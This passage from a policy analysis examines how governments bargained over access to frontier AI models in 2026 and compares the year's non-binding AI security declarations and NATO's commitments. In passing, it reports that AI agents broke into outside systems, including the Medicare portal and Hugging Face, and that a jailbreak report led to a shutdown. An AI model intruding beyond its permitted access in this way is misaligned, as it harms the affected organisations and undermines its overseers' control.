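A supplier facing ten governments could avoid giving in to them by offering each one a private deal, such as early access to its next model, that is worth $1 million to the government and costs the company the same. A government confident that at least four others will hold out should refuse, because the guarantee is worth $4 million. One that expects the others to accept should take the deal while it can. If six accept, the remaining four put only $20 million at risk, which is no more than the guarantee would cost, so the company can withhold the guarantee and spend $6 million instead of $20 million.

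Governments give in because each fears being the only one to hold out, just as members of a network protect themselves too little because they doubt their partners. The home state can also make private deals, and it may not have to give anything up for them, since it only has to approve some allies before others.

Some governments would rather depend on different suppliers. Helsing, a German defence company, has formed an alliance with the French developer Mistral to build military AI in Europe. How much this helps a government depends on which dependency it wants to end.

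| Option | Dependence on the company | Dependence on the home state |
|---|---|---|
| Second supplier in the same state | Lower | Unchanged |
| Copy of the model on the government's own machines | The company can't switch it off | No sudden cut-off, but the home state can withhold the next version |
| Supplier in another friendly state | Lower | Spread across two states |
| Domestic supplier | Still depends on a company | Lower, though the chips may be foreign |
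| Open-weight model | Nobody can switch it off | Nobody can switch it off, but it may be months behind |

Capability also matters. Suppose an American model finds 100 flaws a month in a government's systems and a European one finds 70. Over a year the European model finds 840 and the American model finds 1,200, or about 1,140 if the US government cuts off access for 18 days. The European model would find more only if the American one were unavailable for more than about 110 days a year. An interruption like the one in June is therefore a poor reason to switch altogether, but a better reason to keep a European model in reserve, especially since the US government might cut off access in the middle of a crisis.

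A substitute can weaken joint bargaining, because a government with its own supplier needs the guarantee less. It can also strengthen joint bargaining by making a threat to leave more believable. The alliance between Helsing and Mistral is also a form of cooperation, although between companies in two countries that already work closely together.

Dependent governments may also keep quiet for fear of offending the supplier or its home state. What happened in Ankara is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Tiirmaa-Klaar attributed it to disagreement among the allies, and fear did not stop EU institutions from publicly asking for Mythos.

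The June shutdown may have given allies another reason not to report flaws. Anthropic believes the government acted on a report of a single jailbreak. If a British or Japanese tester finds the next one and reports it, their own government could lose access to the model. That risk would weaken the strongest reason for cooperation, which is that users of the same model gain by telling each other about its flaws.

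### What happened in 2026

The record on access mostly supports the prediction that dependence hinders cooperation. A few countries evaluated Mythos early while others waited for access. Access later widened through a company's programme that admitted organisations one by one, and no group of allies had negotiated a common right to it. The allies went to Ankara a week after the shutdown with no plan to discuss the shutdown formally, and European companies were already building an alternative.

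Governments have cooperated more on sharing information than on bargaining as a group. The Five Eyes governments issued a joint warning about AI-enabled hacking in June, nine governments have tested agents together, and Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October. A likely reason is that a government usually loses nothing by sharing a warning, but may lose its priority access to AI by joining a bargaining group.

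The evidence covers only a few months, and the shutdown was short. A six-month ban might have united the allies, or it might have led them to approach Washington separately even sooner.

The European Union is the main exception. It already had common institutions, which let it request access on behalf of 27 countries, and The Next Web lists it among the places that Glasswing reached in June. It isn't clear that the request made the difference, since Anthropic had its own reasons to want European customers. Allies without common institutions would have to agree on what to demand while Washington and the companies were offering each of them access separately.

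## What the agreements of 2026 oblige their members to do

Between June and November 2026, governments put their names to four texts on AI security: a statement by the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, the Paris Declaration and the San Francisco Declaration. None of the four is a treaty. NATO's members are bound to help each other, but they decide case by case whether a cyberattack triggers that obligation. Britain and Canada each belong to four of these five arrangements, the most of any government, and China belongs to none.

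### Advice and appeals

On 22 June the heads of six agencies, two American and one from each of the other Five Eyes states, warned business leaders that AI would transform hacking within months. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they urge companies to take steps that they admit are not new: disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install fixes faster, deal with unsupported software, control who can log in and rehearse for breaches.

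The agencies call their sharing of threat information critical to "our collective security", using the term in its loose sense. They promise each other nothing in the statement, and a company that ignores the advice breaks no rule. The five governments may owe each other warnings under older, secret arrangements, but the statement doesn't add to those obligations.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) came out on 21 September and lists 22 leaders from 20 states and the European Commission. The states include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China, which have the most frontier developers, are not on the list, and neither are Britain, Japan and France. Le Monde Informatique reported France's absence at the time in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

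The leaders ask companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The signatories run governments, so they are partly making these requests of themselves, but they don't name a standard, a date or anything they will do first. They want testing before release to be "mandatory", yet they address this request to companies, when only governments can require it of every company.

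The leaders also want countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. This is the closest any of the four texts comes to helping a member that can't pay, although nobody offered any money.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 people, many of them by video. *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that they included the leaders of eight other countries, the US Treasury secretary, the heads of several AI companies, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. They agreed on a text, which the French government published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) and the Dutch government as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Companies signed it alongside governments, which they could not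 have done with an ordinary treaty.

The Canadian and Dutch lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups. The Dutch list, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. It isn't clear whether Sakana withdrew. The nine companies on both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

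The US Treasury secretary took part, but *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the list of participants included no official EU representative. Google's absence from the signatories is awkward for Britain because the company's main AI laboratory is based in London.

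The firmest promises are about openness and control. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for tests and results. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to building ways to shut down models within their control. This includes models in training or internal use, which matters because an internal model broke into the Medicare portal. Governments commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels.

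The wording on incidents gets weaker as it gets more specific. The signatories are "committed" to information sharing and early warning in general. For sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control, they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Governments also recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but none says when it will change its own law.

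The promise to support outside testing has so many qualifications that it is hard to see what would break it. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in a way consistent with existing practices, so a company that currently keeps evaluators out could argue that it is following its existing practice.

The declaration commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but each country's own authorities set or recognise those standards, so the minimum can vary by country. Two signatories might require data centres that hold model weights to reach SL4, which should stop most operations by state hackers, while a third requires only SL2. Companies in all three countries could comply strictly, and a crime syndicate could still steal weights from an SL2 data centre in the third.

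This freedom may have helped some governments to sign. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could oversee models differently. Libnanews also notes that the French announcement had no timetable or sanctions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Such a limit might be a level of hacking ability above which nobody would release a model without agreed safeguards.

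### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs that AI needs. VOA (2026) reports that the United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel, to reduce dependence on suppliers that might use that dependence as leverage. In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, members call a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security".

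By its second summit, in June 2026, Pax Silica had quickly grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Canada and Mexico were not members. At the summit, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

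Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Anews reports that an American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, was not among the first ten.

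The text, which Tulsa Today printed in full, uses "super intelligence" (SI) where most people would write "AI". US documents now often use this term, but elsewhere superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. Most of what the signatories want to protect already exists, though a reader could easily think they were protecting some future technology. According to a footnote, the term refers to artificial intelligence for "some participants", which leaves it unclear what the others mean.

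The San Francisco text covers two categories. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, components and knowledge whose theft would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications, energy supplies and digital platforms. The signatories don't name model weights, but weights seem to fit the first category well, and a data centre probably fits the second. San Francisco is the only one of the four texts with wording about theft that clearly suits stolen weights.

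The promises are weaker than some of the coverage suggests. VOA describes a "shared security framework" and reports that the signatories will work together to stop theft and smuggling. In the text, the signatories declare a common understanding that protecting these things is essential, and reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies". Each country therefore keeps its own rules, as in an export-control group. The one new step is a decision to set up working groups. The five proposed groups cover policy frameworks, adoption of AI, supply chains, secure supply hubs, and "SI security and resilience".

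The signatories also affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". This would be accurate for a total-effort good, such as limiting chip smuggling, but it is too optimistic for preventing the theft of model weights, because nine vigilant members can't make up for a tenth that guards its copy badly.

The day after the signing, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on chips and rented computing. The rule ties Singapore's supply of advanced chips partly to the quality of its export controls, which gives Singapore a much clearer reason to tighten its checks than the declaration does.

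### When NATO treats a cyberattack as an armed attack

At their Wales summit in 2014, NATO's leaders declared that cyber defence was part of collective defence. They left the North Atlantic Council, which decides by consensus of all the allies, to judge case by case whether a cyberattack triggers Article 5. In Brussels in 2021 they added that several significant cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack.

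NATO has never published a threshold, such as a number of deaths or an amount of damage. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay just below it. But without a published threshold, a victim can't be sure of getting help.

The best test so far came in 2022, when a cyberattack took down many of the Albanian government's online services. Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, later said he had considered invoking NATO's Article 5 and decided against it. The United States nevertheless sent investigators and imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. An ally can therefore get useful help without Article 5, but its partners choose what help to give, if any.

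NATO's other articles may matter more for AI. Under Article 4, the allies consult whenever one of them thinks its security is under threat. Article 3 gives them a general duty to be able to resist attack, and in 2016 they supplemented it with a pledge to strengthen their own cyber defences. They mostly assess their own progress on that pledge, which is a weak check.

The table compares the five arrangements.

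| | Five Eyes statement | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | San Francisco Declaration | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Six agencies from five states | Leaders from 20 states and the European Commission | Nine governments, nine companies | Ten governments | 32 states |
| Notable absentees | Every other state | US, China, UK, France, Japan | US, China, Google, Meta | China, Canada, Taiwan, EU | Australia, Japan, South Korea |
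| What members want to protect | Organisations' computer systems | Society, from badly controlled frontier models | Society, from misuse and loss of control | AI supply chains and infrastructure | Allies' territory and forces |
| Main promise | None, only advice | None, only requests | Common testing framework, published findings, shutdown mechanisms | Working groups | To treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all |
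| Minimum standard | None | Leaders ask for one | Each country's own | None yet | Capacity to resist attack, with no figure for cyber defence |
| Checking | None | Leaders ask for independent testing | Independent testing "where appropriate" | None | Mostly self-assessment for cyber defence |
| Duty to help | None | None | None | None | Yes, but each ally chooses how |
| If a member falls short | Nothing | Nothing | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |

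### A theft from a British data centre

Suppose an American company that signed the Paris Declaration keeps a copy of an unreleased frontier model in a data centre near London, and a hostile state's hackers copy the weights. Britain is in every arrangement except the Call for Control, so the agreements should cover a theft there as well as almost anywhere.

None of the five arrangements requires anyone to report the theft. The Paris wording suggests that the company should tell the British government and that Britain should tell others, because such a theft is clearly a serious cyber incident. But the signatories only recognised the value of doing so. The American government, which has legal power over the company, isn't a signatory. Britain's cyber agency would probably warn its Five Eyes partners anyway, out of habit and self-interest, but it would have less reason to warn Sierra Leone.

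The only guidance on how soon members should warn their allies is the word "timely" in the Paris text. Suppose the hackers need 60 days to use the model effectively, and an ally needs 30 days to prepare once it has been warned. If the warning takes two days, the ally is ready 28 days early. If it takes 84 days, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal did, the ally is exposed for 54 days. Few people would call 84 days timely, but the signatories haven't agreed on a deadline.

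Only NATO's members might have to help Britain, and only if Britain asked and all the allies agreed that copying a file amounted to an armed attack. That seems very unlikely. If the hackers later used the model to shut down British hospitals or power stations, the case would be much stronger, but the allies would be responding to that attack rather than the theft. Even then, each ally could decide that a statement of support was enough.

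The shutdown mechanisms that developers promised in Paris wouldn't help with the stolen copy, because they cover operations within a developer's control and the copy is running on somebody else's computers.

British authorities could inspect the data centre if British law allows it. The evaluators in the Paris text examine models rather than data centres. If Japan hosted another copy of the model on similar equipment, neither the Paris nor the San Francisco declaration, both of which it signed, would give it a right to see how the hackers got in or to check whether Britain had fixed the problem.

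Moving the data centre to another country would change only some of these obligations. In Canada, the Call for Control would apply instead of the San Francisco Declaration. The Call includes a request to share reports of serious safety incidents, which would cover a theft if it counts as one. In the United Arab Emirates, both the Call and the Declaration would apply, but NATO's promise would not, because it covers attacks in Europe and North America. If the model belonged to Google, the Paris promises would not apply to its owner, because Google made none of them.

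For the other governments, the Netherlands might be the best place for a theft to happen, because a developer covered by the EU's AI Act would have to tell the EU's regulators within two to 15 days, depending on how serious the breach was. That is the only hard deadline in this example, and it comes from a law older than all four of the new texts.

### What the texts do for the weakest member

The four new texts mostly offer weak members information. None of them sets a minimum standard with checks on compliance, provides money, or gives weak members a reason to fear exclusion.

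The Five Eyes statement could still help an organisation that doesn't know what to do, but not a hospital that knows it should replace its old computers and can't afford to.

The Call for Control consists almost entirely of views its signatories share. They ask for the right things, including shared standards and verification, but signing does not immediately make a weak member better protected.

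If the repository is created, the Paris Declaration should do the most to spread information, because small institutes could then use tests they could never have developed themselves. The declaration leaves the weakest member's minimum standard to that member's own government.

The San Francisco Declaration could do the most to raise the minimum level of security, because the United States controls something the other members want. So far, however, the members have agreed only on what deserves protection. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* argues that Washington needs to offer its partners clear incentives, including money, instead of only making requests. It suggests, for example, that the US Defense Department sign a 20-year agreement to buy the output of an allied plant that processes gallium, a metal used in some chips. By the same reasoning, if Washington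 wants a poorer partner's data centres to guard model weights as well as an American laboratory does, it may have to pay part of the cost.

NATO offers help after an attack, which is too late if model weights have already been stolen. Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty could in principle support a standard for protecting AI systems, but the allies would have to agree on one and let somebody check that they meet it.

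### Are non-binding texts worth having?

Agreements short of a treaty have the advantage of speed. The Paris Declaration followed the Call for Control by seven weeks, and Pax Silica grew from six countries to more than 20 in about half a year. Treaties are much slower. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, for example, has still not taken effect. A treaty drafted in early 2026 might also have missed the year's main problem, which turned out to be developers' own agents breaking into other people's systems.

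Non-binding texts can also attract more members. Bahrain, Canada and Sierra Leone would probably struggle to agree on a detailed law, but they can all sign a declaration, and companies can sign it too. The value of this breadth depends on the risk. Every extra country helps in developing shared test methods in many languages. But preventing the theft of model weights depends on signatures from the companies and states that hold frontier models, so Google's would add more than those of ten governments that hold none.

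Supporters also see these texts as a base for later work. In Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, Erez Askal, head of Israel's national AI directorate, describes the San Francisco Declaration as a move towards practical cooperation. Bean acknowledges that critics have called Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, but still thinks it is the best-placed group of its kind. In a working group, officials can settle details that heads of government would never have time for, such as whom to call in an emergency outside working hours.

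A public declaration without enforcement could be enough for members that held back only because they doubted each other, provided each could see that the others had kept their word, but not for members that would gain by breaking the promise. Sending a warning about a stolen model usually takes little effort, while protecting a data centre from state hackers is expensive. Non-binding texts are therefore more promising for warnings than for guarding weights, although a company that fears embarrassment may be reluctant to send a warning.

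A more serious criticism is that a weak text can take the place of a strong one, because a government that has signed any text can tell voters it has acted. It can also choose which text to follow. Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom belong to Pax Silica, whose June declaration favours light regulation, and all five also agreed in Paris to strict compliance with rigorous safety standards. Light regulation and strict compliance are compatible if the standards are few and clear, but a government that wanted to do very little could cite the declaration and neglect the standards.

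An agreement's legal force may matter less than whether anyone checks compliance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, works through recommendations rather than a treaty. Its members inspect each other's laws and publish the results. In 2000 and 2001 it named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, which made foreign banks more careful about dealing with them. By late 2006 all of them had done enough to get off the list. Researchers disagree about how much money laundering this prevented, but it did change laws in places that had signed nothing. Pax Silica has no inspections, though its members have similar leverage because they control most of the supply of advanced chips.

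Some of the promises are specific enough for outsiders to check. By the time Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, the Paris signatories should have a public repository containing test results, and the San Francisco working group on security should have decided whether its members must tell each other about a theft, and within how many days. Libnanews reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency.

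## Allies only, or rivals too?

China belongs to none of the arrangements in the previous section, though its companies build some of the world's most capable models. A small group of allies can set a high minimum standard, but it leaves out states whose failures could harm its members. Including rivals covers more of the danger, but may require a standard low enough for everyone to accept.

Suppose six states have frontier developers, of which four are allies and two are their rivals. A serious breach in any of the six harms them all. Without an agreement, each ally has a 10% chance of a serious breach in a year. The four allies could agree on a strict standard that cuts their risk to 2% each. All six could agree only on a looser standard, which would leave each state with a 6% risk. The table shows the chance of at least one breach, which depends on how careful the rivals would be if left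 to themselves.

| Arrangement | Rivals at 10% if left out | Rivals at 20% if left out |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 47% | 58% |
| Allies only, strict standard | 25% | 41% |
| All six, loose standard | 31% | 31% |
| Strict for allies, loose for rivals | 18% | 18% |

The strict allied standard is better than the loose common one if the rivals are fairly careful, with each one's risk below about 13.5%. But the choice of standard may also affect that risk. If being left out made the rivals hurry, and each one's risk rose from 10% to 15%, the allies-only figure would rise from 25% to 33% and the loose common standard would be better.

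The last row is best in both columns. But rivals may refuse to sign even a loose standard with states that are restricting their chip supply, and the allies' companies will complain about rules their competitors don't face. If security depends strictly on the weakest link, the allies' extra effort would also be wasted.

### Starting with allies

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants governments to have the power to keep dangerous models off the market. Internationally, he favours a coalition of democracies. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), a critique for the Toda Peace Institute, members would coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and keep them from adversaries. Universal membership would be a longer-term hope.

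Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposes outside evaluators based inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Global cooperation has to include China if it is to affect the pace of Chinese developers, so the September plan depends on rivals more than the June coalition did.

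Zelikow and colleagues propose three circles of cooperation, each wider than the last. The smallest would study what enemies could do with advanced AI and prepare countermeasures. This might mean building models trained to do terrible harm, to learn how to recognise and stop them. A government could hardly do that alongside a rival. Zelikow and colleagues would start the smallest circle with the British and American testing institutes and add other allies case by case. They advise against admitting all the Five Eyes automatically, because that group grew out of a different task, intercepting communications.

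The second circle would include states that supply computing power. Outside China, the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the hardware supply chain. Zelikow and colleagues would welcome China into this circle if it set up its own testing institute. Their precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where states that cooperate on nuclear defence sit with states outside their alliance, including China, which joined in 2004.

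The widest circle would share scientific knowledge and the benefits of AI. An example is the international scientific report on AI safety, whose panel had 30 member countries in 2024, including China.

This design lets allies keep their secrets while still talking to everyone else. But the outer circles offer much less protection than what the last row of the table describes, because a scientific report sets no minimum standard. Zelikow and colleagues thought it was too early for more. They noted that the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement, and only after the worst of their confrontation had passed.

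Belfield proposes a closer allied arrangement, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. He thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large companies or separate national projects. It would give thieves fewer targets, but it would also make the allies more dependent on Washington, which showed in June that it could cut off their access to a model overnight. After a pilot project and years of growth, Belfield's plan ends with agreements with adversaries.

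### Including rivals from the start

Ryan argues that a coalition can't see or govern enough of the risk. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people in every bloc. Inspectors need access wherever the danger is, but a coalition can inspect only its members. He also thinks states are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Ryan says developing countries appear in Amodei's June essay only as recipients of benefits, although their hospitals and computer systems are among the most exposed.

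Inspection is the strongest argument for including rivals, because democracies can't find out what a Chinese laboratory is doing by trusting one another. The strength of the argument about legitimacy depends on the rule. The consent of a country that buys its models from abroad matters for a ban on chip smuggling, which it can undermine, but matters less for a rule that Google must guard its model weights, which it can do little to obstruct.

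Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on checking frontier AI before the next big jump in capability. He concedes that this could be hard. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Ryan argues that this difficulty is a reason to start early.

He also cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as institutions built for rivals as well as friends. Both did include rivals, but their main job was to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty let five states keep theirs, including the United States, the Soviet Union and later China. The IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to states that agreed to forgo such weapons, and the superpowers limited their own arsenals through separate treaties with each other. In AI, the states that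 most need checking are the United States and China, so an agency modelled on the IAEA would have to begin by inspecting the kind of states that the IAEA mostly exempts.

Belfield nevertheless proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor whether developers follow them, and help more countries use AI. It might develop in stages, with testing institutes first comparing methods, governments then turning the best ones into common standards, and inspections coming last. The IAEA also started small, with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

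A Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to take part, because only those whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Belfield points out that the chip supply chain suits such controls because many of its steps depend on one to three companies, while each controlled good in nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The threat to withhold chips would probably work well on a country like Malaysia, which wants data centres and can't make the chips itself, but less well on China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China's chip makers are probably many years behind. If he is right, access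 to US chips is still worth something to China, though less each year.

China objects to the allied approach on principle. VOA reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to the San Francisco Declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings" and divisions along ideological lines. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories a "small circle" and predicts that shutting China out will raise costs and slow innovation.

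China has an interest in this argument because it wants the chips. The commentary is also mainly about trade, and an arrangement can be bad for trade and still reduce theft. But the objection matters whether or not it is sincere, because if China sees allied security rules as a blockade, it has less reason to accept any common standard.

### When collective security works

Political scientists had a similar argument about European security after the Cold War. Charles and Clifford Kupchan, in "Concerts, Collective Security, and the Future of Europe" (1991), favoured collective security run by a small group of major powers. Their model was the Concert of Europe, in which the powers that had defeated Napoleonic France managed crises together after 1815 and admitted France within three years.

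The Kupchans set three conditions for collective security. No member can be too strong for the others to punish. The major powers must have compatible ideas of an acceptable international order and some sense of belonging to the same community.

John Mearsheimer, in "The False Promise of International Institutions" (1994–95), replied that collective security requires states to trust each other, and that its proponents haven't explained how they would come to do so. A state can't be sure of a rival's intentions, and it may not survive misjudging them. He also doubted that members would agree on who the aggressor was, or would fight for a distant victim. The Kupchans answered in 1995 that if some members failed to act, the threatened ones could still defend themselves together, as they would have done without the institution. But they could do so only if they had kept up their own defences.

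An AI group limited to the United States and its allies would struggle to meet the first condition, because the other members probably couldn't punish the United States. Adding China would make the condition easier to meet, because China could punish the United States. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (2026) describes two means China has, controls on rare earths and a suspended ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to America.

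It would make the other two harder. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, says dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but China wants more than a few countries to set the rules. Mearsheimer's doubts therefore seem well founded for any promise by the two powers to punish each other's rule-breaking. They apply less to agreements that each side would want to keep anyway.

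### What a race does to safety

Being left out might lead a rival to hurry, as in the six-state example. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster in which everyone loses everything.

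The model covers different numbers of teams and different assumptions about what the teams know. The table gives its results for teams that care only about winning, with skill ranging from 0 to 4, so skill matters more than cutting corners.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own skill | 8% | 33% |
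| Everyone's skill | 23% | 45% |

More competitors make a disaster more likely because the leader usually has a smaller lead. More surprisingly, knowing the teams' skill can also make a disaster more likely. Teams that know nothing about anyone's skill can't tell whether cutting corners would win them the race, and with only two teams it isn't worth the risk. When everyone's skill is public, a leader that is 0.3 ahead has to cut its safety to 0.3, where 1 is completely safe, or the second team could overtake it. A leader that is more than 1 ahead can be completely safe, but such a lead is less common with five teams.

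The risk of disaster also depends on how hostile the teams are to each other. Suppose five teams know each other's skill, and each regards another's safe victory as half as good as its own. The chance of disaster is then 27%. If the teams merged into two blocs with the same attitude, it would fall to 12%. If the two blocs cared only about beating each other, it would be 23%. An allied project like Belfield's could therefore lose most of its benefit if it made the rivalry with China more bitter.

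These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that one winner takes everything, only the winner's precautions matter, and nobody can make an agreement. In practice, developers release models within months of each other, and an accident at a trailing developer can also do harm. Still, governments may act as though the winner will take everything. After the Shenzhen summit in November, President Trump said of super intelligence, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to a CBS News report cited in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

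The result about information applies to knowledge of who is ahead, so it does not rule out all cooperation on testing with a rival. Two governments can exchange testing methods without exchanging scores. The model also gives teams no way to show that they are being careful, and it leaves out the safety agreements that such information could make possible.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

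When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Stan notes that the White House fact sheet didn't define an incident. Before the visit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threatened national security, which would be a fairly narrow category. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

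Bessent hoped for more from the next meeting, in Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The incident channel was still not working days before the summit. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the two governments had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

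On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued its rule on chips and rented computing, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi met three days later.

| Subject | What came out of Shenzhen | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI cooperation in general | A pledge to do more | In the Chinese account of the talks |
| AI safety | Xi called for closer coordination and for AI to stay under human control | Xi's own words, through Xinhua |
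| Military AI | No major operation without a person involved | Bessent's account on television |
| Incident channel | No opening date in the press accounts | Agreed in September |
| Exchange of testing methods | No exchange in the press accounts | Bessent's hope on 10 November |

Xi's remarks appear in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The understanding on military AI is the most specific result, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put it in a written statement after the talks. In 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the affirmation. The 2026 understanding covers more kinds of force than the 2024 affirmation but is easier to deny.

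TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the governments haven't said which operations count as major or how much a person must do in them. An officer is involved in a decision whether he studies the evidence for an hour or only presses a button when a machine prompts him.

Talks between Washington and Beijing have produced little, but they continued in the same week as a new round of chip controls. In *Before the first AI crisis*, a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) think the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Three summits in a year may have begun to form one, though a habit that depends on the two presidents' friendship could end when either leaves office.

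### Whether a warning channel needs trust

Enemies have kept such channels open before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Neither agreement required goodwill, because each side wanted to keep the other from mistaking an accident for an attack.

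The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese bank during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that nobody had ordered the break-in.

Beijing still has to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose one in five such intrusions is deliberate, and the United States always reports the accidental ones. If it also claimed every deliberate attack was an accident, Beijing would learn nothing from the message, and the chance that the intrusion was deliberate would still be 20%. If the United States lied about only one deliberate attack in ten, that chance would fall to about 2% once the message arrived.

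A sender can easily lie in a message that says only "this was an accident." A real attacker would not want to list the computers the agent entered and how it got in, because the bank could use those details to throw the intruder out. The channel should therefore require technical details that help the victim, and each side can check those against its own records without trusting the other.

Several kinds of incident would still go unreported. Washington wouldn't use the channel to tell Beijing that Chinese hackers had stolen an American model. Either government might hide an accident that revealed how capable its newest model was, or one that nobody abroad had noticed. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion of 1986 until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Within months, governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear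 accidents.

A government also can't pass on what its companies haven't told it. A channel that works in minutes is of little use if a company takes nearly three months to report, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal, so domestic reporting rules may matter more than the channel itself.

A crisis line between rivals works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. Chinese officials have sometimes treated such contacts as a favour they can withdraw to show displeasure. Routine weekly test messages between duty officers would be harder to suspend than a call between ministers, and both sides would notice a missed message before a crisis.

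### What checking would make possible

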